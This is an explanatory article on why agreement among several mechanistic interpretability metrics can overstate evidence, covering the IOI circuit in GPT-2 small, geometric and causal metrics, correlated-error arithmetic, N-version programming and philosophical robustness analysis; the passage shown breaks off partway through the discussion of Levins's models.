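# When Several Interpretability Metrics Agree: Correlated Measures and False Convergence

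## What interpretability metrics measure and why researchers report several

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Researchers therefore form hypotheses about what the parts of a trained network represent or compute, and test them with metrics. A metric here is any procedure that scores a claim about a network's internals.

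Papers often report several metrics and treat their agreement as confirmation of a claim. This is sound only if the metrics would not all be wrong together. Metrics can also agree because of something they share, whether or not the claim is true. When they agree on a false claim for this reason, it is an example of false convergence.

### A circuit for indirect object identification

One of the most studied claims in the field concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). To do it, the model has to find the name that occurs only once.

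In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed that the network produces this behaviour mainly through 26 of its 144 attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. On their account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour in this way.

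Wang and colleagues' main evidence was the difference between two logits, the raw numbers that the network computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then converts into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit that was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, 87% of that difference remained.

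That is a high score, but it does not single out this circuit, because a simpler version that left out two of the seven groups of heads did about as well. Wang and colleagues also removed further heads from both the circuit and the full network and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but when a search picked heads to expose differences, the gap between the two reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The network's backup heads are part of the difficulty. When the researchers disabled the main name-copying heads, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

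Later work found that the score also depends on how researchers measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with small, reasonable-looking changes to the method, and the circuit scored well over 100% under some of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on the paper's measure and agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences where the network picks the right name. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the network's errors. A circuit that gets the answer right where the network gets it wrong may describe a good way to do the task without accurately describing what GPT-2 small does.

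### Geometric metrics

A geometric metric compares how inputs are arranged in activation space. Each input produces a list of activations (output values) in a layer, and these are the input's coordinates in a space with one dimension per neuron. In the IOI case, a researcher could test whether sentences with the same recipient lie close together in a late layer, and whether the same arrangement appears in a second network. Because the neurons of the two networks do not correspond to one another, the researcher would compare how the inputs relate to each other within each network, rather than comparing coordinates directly.

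Let $X$ and $Y$ be two tables of activations for the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be their rows for input $i$.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where it serves to compare brain recordings with models. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each space, and then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_s\big(\mathrm{vec}(D^X),\,\mathrm{vec}(D^Y)\big),\qquad D^X_{ij}=d(x_i,x_j)$$

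Here $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the $n(n-1)/2$ distances, and $\rho_s$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which uses only their rank order. With Spearman's correlation, RSA gives two spaces a perfect score if they rank all the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest, even if the distances themselves differ. The researcher has to choose the distance measure $d$.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products in place of ranked distances. After subtracting the mean from each column,

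$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals $\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$, so CKA, too, compares two tables of pairwise relations. It runs from 0 to 1. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set out, the score stays the same if one rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales either space. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. A difference confined to a low-variance direction hardly moves it, even if the network relies on that direction.

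Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points to fit another as closely as possible.

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\big(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*\big)^{1/2}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). A value of zero means a perfect fit. Only rotation and reflection leave the value unchanged, so researchers who do not want position and overall size to count must centre and rescale the activations first.

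Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap keeps the least information. For each input $i$, it takes the set $A_i$ of the $k$ closest inputs in the first space and the set $B_i$ of the $k$ closest in the second, and counts how many inputs appear in both:

$$m_k=\frac{|A_1\cap B_1|+\dots+|A_n\cap B_n|}{nk}$$

The score depends on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how near they are or how the more distant inputs are arranged. It also depends on $k$ and $n$, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it must approach 1 as $k$ approaches the total number of inputs.

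Two unrelated sets of activations usually don't score zero on these metrics, and the score they get is called the metric's null baseline. For neighbour overlap with $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives a baseline of $k/(n-1)$, which is the chance that a neighbour in one space is also a neighbour in an unrelated one. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%. CKA's baseline is harder to keep small because it grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs.

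### Causal metrics

The arrangement of activations shows what information a layer contains, but not whether later layers use it. The same limit applies to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property, such as the recipient's name, from a layer's activations. A probe can predict the property accurately even when that information has no effect on the output.

Causal metrics address this by changing part of the computation and scoring the effect on the output. In an ablation, the researcher runs the network $M$ on an input $x$ and overwrites some activations $a$ with other values $\tilde a$. To test a circuit $C$, one usually overwrites everything outside it:

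$$M\big(x \mid do(a=\tilde a)\big),\qquad a\notin C$$

The replacement values matter a great deal. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, which is simple, but zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on the activations' usual average. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name was in a given position but not which name it was. Resampling ablation copies in the activations from one other input.

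Copying activations between inputs is also called activation patching, and researchers use it to locate information as well as to test circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of patching activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry information that differs between the prompts. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

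Researchers also choose whether to ablate whole components or only single connections between them, and whether to do so at every position in the text or only at some. They can also ablate the circuit itself, which should make the behaviour disappear. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

The intervention changes the network's output, and the researcher then has to score the change. For circuits, this score is usually called faithfulness, and it measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the network's output. Researchers commonly use three versions of it.

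Logit difference recovered is the version behind the 87% for the IOI circuit. If $\Delta_C(x)$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer when only the circuit is intact, and $\Delta_M(x)$ is the same quantity for the full network, then

$$F_{\mathrm{LD}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_M(x)]}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network on average, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel. The score can also exceed 1, and one circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reached 3.48. The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher values for the IOI circuit when they calculated the ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios.

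Probability difference uses probabilities instead of logits. Both metrics measure only the answers the researcher has chosen, so a circuit could distort the probabilities of all other words without changing the logit difference.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole output. With $p_M$ and $p_C$ for the probabilities that the network and the circuit assign to each token $t$, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, define faithfulness as

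$$F_{\mathrm{KL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_t p_M(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(t\mid x)}{p_C(t\mid x)}$$

When negative KL divergence is used as the score, zero is a perfect match and lower values are worse. KL divergence does not separate tokens that matter for the task from those that do not, so a circuit can score worse for failing to reproduce behaviour it was not meant to explain.

Interchange interventions test a more specific claim, namely that a set of components $S$ carries a particular piece of information. The researcher takes a base input $x$ and a donor input $x'$ with a different correct answer, copies the activations of $S$ from the donor run into the base run, and checks whether the network now gives the donor's answer. The success rate, or interchange intervention accuracy, is

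$$\mu_S=\Pr\big[\hat y\big(x;\,a_S\leftarrow a_S(x')\big)=y(x')\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the network's answer after the swap and $y(x')$ is the answer that the donor calls for. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, applied this to IOI with donor sentences that repeat the other name. They swapped heads at the last position in the sentence and asked for a success rate above 90%. In GPT-2 small, three heads are enough. In each of five networks that share an architecture and training recipe and differ only in their random seed, two are enough.

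The three-head and 26-head findings need not conflict, even though both are answers to a question like "which part of the network does IOI?" The swap shows where the result is held at the last step, whereas the 26-head circuit includes the heads that computed it earlier.

### Why researchers report several metrics

In most sciences, researchers can check an instrument against cases where the answer is known, but interpretability has few such cases. Sharkey and colleagues note that a ground-truth explanation is available for toy networks with hand-written weights. Trained language models have no comparable ground truth, and it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible.

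Even knowing the program a network implements does not always settle which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied small networks whose weights come from compiling a program. One network outputs, at each position, the share of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling leaves it intact, so the connection can be left out. Which circuit is correct depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

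Geometric metrics have a similar problem. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that nothing outside these metrics establishes what a good similarity score would be. For their own study, they had to find an unusual domain, vowel acoustics, where the correct arrangement can be measured without using any of the networks being compared.

So researchers compare metrics with each other. Each one discards some information, and it seems reasonable to hope that another will capture it. Sharkey and colleagues also write that testing a hypothesis about a network often takes several approaches, and they complain that the field has too often presented hypotheses as conclusions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating claims along five separate dimensions.

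The difficulty is in deciding how much the extra scores are worth. Suppose that one metric already supports a claim about a network. How much more confident should a reader be when a second metric supports it too, or a third, or a fifth? If the second score is the first one converted from a fraction to a percentage, the answer is not at all. If the metrics are independent, meaning roughly that they have no tendency to be wrong on the same occasions, then each new agreement can add a good deal. Real sets of metrics fall somewhere in between, and counting them does not reveal where. What helps is to look at what they have in common:

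- The network. Every score for the 26-head circuit comes from one trained copy of GPT-2 small. If that copy is unusual, all the metrics will agree on a finding that does not hold for its siblings, as the difference between two heads and three suggests.
- The inputs. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. A regularity of the templates can look like a regularity of the network to any metric computed on them. Khaous and Wisniewski stress that the choice and grouping of inputs comes before any formula, so switching to a better formula cannot repair it.
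- Preprocessing. This includes centring, rescaling, reducing the number of dimensions, and choosing which layer and which position in the text to analyse.
- The intervention. Geng and colleagues compute KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference from the same runs of each circuit. If the replaced activations push the network into an odd state, that affects all three, and such scores can in fact fail together.
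- The formula. CKA and Procrustes distance look quite different on paper, but both depend on the matrix $X^\top Y$.
- Assumptions. The IOI work takes attention heads as its units and leaves the network's other main components, the MLP layers, untouched. Any metric that scores the resulting circuit takes over that division of the network.
- The analyst. The same person usually picks the metrics, the thresholds and the layers, sometimes after seeing results. Huh and colleagues, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), wanted to know whether different networks come to represent the world alike. They first tried CKA, saw only a very weak trend, and moved to neighbour overlap on the grounds that CKA was too strict for their purpose. They were open about this and the reason is a fair one. Where a paper does not mention the metrics that its authors tried and dropped, a reader has no way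 of telling how much of the agreement comes from selection.

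## When agreement counts as independent evidence

How much agreement between metrics counts as evidence depends on whether their errors coincide. Metrics can make different mistakes even if they share a network or a dataset, and seemingly unrelated metrics can also fail together. Probability theory defines shared error exactly and shows that a small amount of it can remove most of the value of an agreement.

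To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a claim either passes or fails on each metric. It passes if its score clears some threshold, such as the 90% success rate that He and colleagues required of their head swaps.

### Conditional independence and correlation

Two metrics are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one metric's verdict gives no information about the other's. Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the verdicts, $T$ for "the claim is true" and $F$ for "the claim is false". The condition is then

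$$P(m_1,m_2\mid T)=P(m_1\mid T)\,P(m_2\mid T)\quad\text{and}\quad P(m_1,m_2\mid F)=P(m_1\mid F)\,P(m_2\mid F)$$

Two good metrics will have correlated verdicts even if they are conditionally independent, meaning that their verdicts are independent among true claims and among false claims. The correlation arises because both metrics pass true claims more often than false ones. For example, if half of 1,000 claims about networks are true, and two metrics each pass 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, each metric passes 500 claims. If their verdicts were uncorrelated, both would pass about 250 of the same claims. If the metrics are conditionally independent, both pass about 320 true claims (0.8 × 0.8 × 500) and 20 false ones (0.2 × 0.2 × 500), for a total of 340 and a correlation of 0.36 between the verdicts.

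More accurate metrics would correlate more strongly, and two perfect ones would correlate perfectly, so a high correlation across claims is no reason to suspect shared error. Researchers can detect shared error only by separating the true claims from the false ones and looking within each group. If both metrics passed 80 of the 500 false claims instead of 20, they would be sharing errors. But this count requires knowing which claims are false, which is what researchers need the metrics to find out.

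Errors can be dependent even when their correlation is zero. Suppose that three metrics each pass 100 of the 500 false claims, and that every pair of metrics jointly passes 20, exactly as independence predicts. If those 20 are the same claims for every pair, all three metrics jointly pass 20 false claims, whereas independence predicts only 4. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies language models that give trading signals, notes that, in general, pairwise correlations do not determine how often three voters are all correct. With numerical scores, even two metrics can have dependent errors with zero correlation. One may make large errors whenever the other does, but in an unrelated direction, so the correlation is zero.

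### Bayes' rule for several metrics

Bayes' rule turns these pass rates into a degree of confidence. Let $m$ stand for all the verdicts together. The rule gives $P(T\mid m)=P(m\mid T)P(T)/P(m)$, and the same with $F$ in place of $T$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(m)$:

$$\frac{P(T\mid m)}{P(F\mid m)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(m\mid T)}{P(m\mid F)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true given the verdicts. It equals the odds before seeing the verdicts times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of these verdicts if the claim is true divided by their probability if it is false.

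For $n$ metrics, the likelihood ratio splits into one factor per metric:

$$\frac{P(m\mid T)}{P(m\mid F)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(m_i\mid T,\,m_1,\dots,m_{i-1})}{P(m_i\mid F,\,m_1,\dots,m_{i-1})}$$

Each factor is conditioned on the earlier verdicts, so what one more metric adds depends on how much more likely a true claim is to pass it than a false one, given that both have passed all the earlier metrics. Under conditional independence, the earlier verdicts make no difference, and each factor simplifies to $P(m_i\mid T)/P(m_i\mid F)$.

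With the pass rates above, one pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three independent passes have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. A reader who began with even odds on the claim would end at 64 to 1 in its favour, a probability of about 98.5%. A reader who began at 10 to 1 against it would end at 6.4 to 1 in its favour.

### When a third pass lowers the odds

Now suppose that 15% of false claims carry an artefact that makes all three metrics pass. The artefact might be a regularity in the templates that generated the inputs, or an unusual state that the intervention pushes the network into. Each metric still passes 20% of false claims overall, so anyone who validated the metrics one at a time would notice no change.

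Of the 500 false claims, 75 carry the artefact and pass everything. Each metric passes 100 false claims in total, so it must pass 25 of the 425 that remain, a rate of 1 in 17. Suppose that the metrics err independently on these. Then all three pass $425/17^3$ of them, or about 0.09 of a claim. The number of false claims that pass all three metrics is therefore 75.09. True claims behave as before, and 0.8³ of them, or 256, pass all three. The odds are

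$$\frac{256}{75.09}\approx 3.4$$

This is far below 64 to 1, and also below the 4 to 1 that a single pass gives. Adding two agreeing metrics leaves the reader slightly less confident than one metric would.

After two passes, 320 true claims and 76.5 false ones remain, a ratio of 4.2 to 1. Almost all of the false claims carry the artefact, so 98% of them pass the third metric. Only 80% of the true claims do, because the metric sometimes fails a true claim by mistake. A third pass therefore counts slightly against a claim. A fail would raise the odds that the claim is true to about 46 to 1 (64 true claims against 1.4 false ones), because claims with the artefact always pass.

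The result depends on how common the artefact is. The table gives the odds after unanimous passes, starting from even odds and holding each metric's overall false-pass rate at 20%.

| False claims with the artefact | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 4 | 13.8 | 30 | 32 |
| 5% | 4 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 15% | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

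If an artefact affects just one false claim in a hundred, three passes are worth half as much, and the fourth and fifth add almost nothing. If a share $a$ of false claims passes every metric, no number of passes can multiply the odds by more than $1/a$, however accurate the metrics are on true claims. This limit is 6.7 for an artefact rate of 15% and 100 for a rate of 1%.

The fall in the odds from 4 to 3.4 also requires the metrics to fail true claims fairly often. If they passed 99% of true claims, the odds after one, two and three passes would be 5.0, 6.4 and 6.5, so the extra metrics would help little but do no harm. Whether the artefact also occurs among true claims matters much less. If it made 15% of those pass as well, with each metric's overall pass rate unchanged, the odds after three passes would be 3.5 to 1.

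Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this kind of hidden failure in several settings, including police identity parades. They assumed, based on earlier experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run parade, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of parades are badly run and the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one parade in ten thousand is badly run, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

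The 15% in the example is invented, and the artefact is unusually simple because it makes every metric wrong every time. But large groups of errors do coincide in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Part of the cause was that the models shared a bias towards "contradiction". Only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions, but wrongly choosing that label accounted for 51% of the mistakes on items that every model got wrong.

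Errors can also coincide more on false claims than on true ones, as they do in the worked example. Li and Hai (2026) showed in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence of quality. They measured pairs of openly available models from different families and found that the average error correlation was about the same for good and bad cases, though individual pairs could differ between the two. A single correlation computed over all claims would hide such differences.

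### The effective number of metrics

Researchers often summarize the dependence among metrics with one number, the effective number of metrics. This is how many independent metrics would provide as much information as the correlated ones in use, and it comes from a calculation about averages.

Let each of $n$ metrics give a numerical score equal to the true value plus an error. Suppose that the errors average zero and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each covariance being $r\sigma^2$:

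$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

If the errors were independent, the average of $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ metrics would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five metrics with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which here is about 1.7. Each error can be treated as the sum of a shared part with variance $r\sigma^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging over more metrics makes the private parts cancel but does not reduce the shared part.

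Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli applied their formula to nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number to only about 2.6.

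The formula is exact for averages when the errors are equally variable and $r$ is the correlation between errors. If $r is instead the correlation between verdicts, the formula treats agreement on correct verdicts as redundancy. The verdicts of the conditionally independent metrics described earlier correlated at 0.36, so three of them would appear to be worth only 1.7 independent metrics.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes the average of standardised errors and holds for raw errors only if their variances are equal. Suppose that two metrics have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 9. The formula counts them as two metrics, but the error of their plain average has a variance of 2.5, so a researcher would do better to use the more accurate metric alone. Interpretability metrics differ in units and noise, so this condition will rarely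 hold without rescaling.

A more serious limitation is that correlation measures only how errors vary together. If every metric overstates a circuit's faithfulness by the same 0.1 on every claim, that error has no variance, so it doesn't affect $r$. Five such metrics could have an effective number of 5 and still show false convergence, with an average that is 0.1 too high.

Yes-or-no verdicts bring a different problem, because two sets of metrics can have the same error rate and the same correlation and yet behave quite differently when they vote. Suppose that each metric is wrong 20% of the time and that the correlation between errors is 0.25, which puts the ceiling on the effective number at 4. Here are two ways that this could come about:

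- Half of the claims are easy, and no metric gets them wrong. On the other half, each metric errs independently 40% of the time. Since most metrics are right even on the hard claims, the majority verdict becomes as reliable as one likes if one adds enough metrics.
- On a quarter of the claims, all the metrics copy one common verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time. On the rest they err independently. However many metrics there are, the majority verdict is wrong on at least 5% of claims.

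According to *Odds Law* (2026), shared causes only slow the majority's convergence on the right answer, as long as they never push the voters' accuracy below one half. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) analyzes voters who copy one another and concludes that the effective number of voters does not determine how much accuracy the majority gains. Li and Hai use a smoother model, in which the voters' underlying scores share a common component, and the majority also has an error rate that adding voters cannot eliminate. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the underlying scores correlate at 0.6, close to the average Li and Hai measured, the majority of an unlimited number of voters would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

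A set of judges with a lower effective number can be more accurate than a set with a higher one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports experiments in which language models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had strongly correlated errors and an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed group of eleven models had an effective number of 3.8 and was right on 91.5%. The three leading models did better because each was so accurate individually. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

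The artefact example has the same problem. Among its false claims, the correlation between the metrics' errors is 0.71, so three metrics have an effective number of 1.2. Three passes are in fact slightly weaker evidence than one, although the effective number implies that they are slightly stronger. The effective number is useful for showing that a set of metrics is more redundant than it looks, but it can't be used to calculate the odds that a claim is true when all the metrics pass it.

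### Why separately built measures fail together

An artefact can make several measures err in the same way. Their errors can also coincide when the set-up contains no shared mistake and the people who developed the measures never spoke to each other. The best evidence for this comes from software engineering.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes, so the majority will almost always be right. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. In the experiment, 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether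 to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times if failures were independent, but this happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

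The shared faults were mostly subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways, depending on which point is in the middle. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second did. The programs used different overall algorithms, which changed how often the mistake caused a failure but did not remove the mistake. A common teacher did not explain the overlap either, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found in a preliminary analysis involved both universities.

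Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Their original conclusion was limited to one small program, and they claimed that voting might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

A repetition with AI programmers supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometric error. They were supposed to find the smallest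 circle containing three points, but they computed the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still helped, as a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times.

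Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate development does not produce independent failures. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them whose version would fail on input $x$. It measures how difficult the input is. Pick two programmers at random. On a particular input their versions fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. But users of the system meet many inputs, so one has to average over them. If $\mu$ is the average of $\theta(x)$, which is also the failure rate of a typical version, then

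$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(X)^2\big]=\mu^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

Independence would give $\mu^2$, and the excess over this is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half of the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected under independence. Seeing tails on one coin makes the 60% condition slightly more likely, which makes tails on the other more likely.

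The effect is small for the coins because 40% and 60% are close together. It becomes large when failures are rare and cluster on a few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of versions to fail. If failures were independent, a majority of five versions would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because difficulty varies between inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. If some inputs cause more than half of all versions to fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

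The argument carries over to interpretability if we replace "program" with "metric" and "input" with "false claim". Some false claims are much harder to catch than others. A circuit made of randomly chosen heads will fail almost any test. But Wang and colleagues' simplified IOI circuit scored about as well as the full one, so a claim that it was the whole mechanism could have passed many otherwise unrelated metrics. The artefact example is an extreme case of the same model, with $\theta$ equal to 1 for 15% of false claims and 1/17 for the rest. In both cases the metrics err independently on any particular claim, but they are not independent given only that a claim is false, because false claims differ in how hard they are to catch.

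Correcting for a separate measure of item difficulty can miss most of the dependence between models' errors. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty for the nine language models. If that kind of difficulty had been the only source of shared error, the models' errors would have had a correlation of about 0.06, but the actual correlation was 0.39. So the models either shared biases of their own or found different items hard than people did.

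What would help is a pair of metrics that find different claims difficult. Ron and colleagues recount that Littlewood and Miller, who extended the Eckhardt–Lee analysis, argued for varying the method of development, and not just the developers. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties of the same claim for two different kinds of metric, with averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mu_A\mu_B+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

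The covariance can be zero, or negative if the claims that one kind of metric gets wrong tend to be easy for the other. For example, CKA can miss low-variance directions, while a metric that ablates such a direction and scores the output does not have this problem, though backup heads can distort its result. In the formula, differences between two methods matter only if they affect whether the methods go wrong on the same claims. Philosophers who study varied evidence have tried to say in general which differences matter.

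## Robustness analysis and the kinds of independence

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods produce it, and they call checking for such agreement "robustness analysis". Most agree that robustness can be a good reason to believe a result, but they disagree about how the methods have to differ.

### The no-coincidence argument

The usual argument for trusting a robust result has four steps:

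1. Several different methods give the same result.
2. If the result is false, all of the methods have gone wrong, and in the same way.
3. Methods that differ enough are very unlikely to do that.
4. So the result is probably true.

By Bayes' rule, the conclusion also requires that the result was not too improbable to begin with. But most of the dispute is about the third step.

The standard example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms and molecules, which some scientists still doubted around 1900. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. If water is not made of molecules, there is no such number to measure. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining the number, based on the viscosity of gases, the random motion of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky, the radioactive decay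 of radium and other phenomena. All thirteen values lay between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³.

If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for these numbers to be close. Suppose each method would then have produced a number between 10²² and 10²⁵, independently of the others and with an equal chance of landing in each tenfold range. The probability that all thirteen would fall within a factor of 1.25 of one another would be less than 1 in 10¹⁶. The methods also relied on such different physics that it is hard to think of a mistake that could have affected all of them.

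Agreement between interpretability metrics is rarely as strong evidence as the agreement among Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number. His values could have differed by orders of magnitude, whereas a claim about a network often just passes or fails. Two independent metrics that each pass 20% of false claims will both pass 4% of them by chance. Even Perrin's results were much better evidence for the existence of molecules than for the exact value of the number, since most of them were higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³.

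### Agreement among models that are partly false

The modern discussion of robustness began in biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended that when every available model contains false assumptions, researchers study the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. He described the truth found this way as "the intersection of independent lies". If the models still lead to similar results, the result probably does not depend on the simplifications.

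One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments and again from a model with a continuous range of them. Both models ignored genetics and assumed that evolution finds the best possible population. So he added a third model, with one gene that has two variants, and reached a similar conclusion.

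Levins also described an agreement that he did not trust. Two quite different models implied that species with a high intrinsic growth rate have smaller populations on average. One was the logistic equation, in which a population $x$ grows at rate $r$ towards a ceiling $K$. The other described many species of predators and prey. He traced both results to the same feature, which was that $r$ controlled how fast a population grew when it was small and also how fast it crashed when it was too large. Nobody had intended $r$ to mean the second thing. If one adds a steady loss to predators to the logistic equation,

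$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{rx(K-x)}{K}-px,$$

the population settles at $K(1-p/r)$ (as long as $r$ is larger than $p$), which is higher for species with a higher growth rate. The two models had agreed, but a small and realistic change reversed the result.

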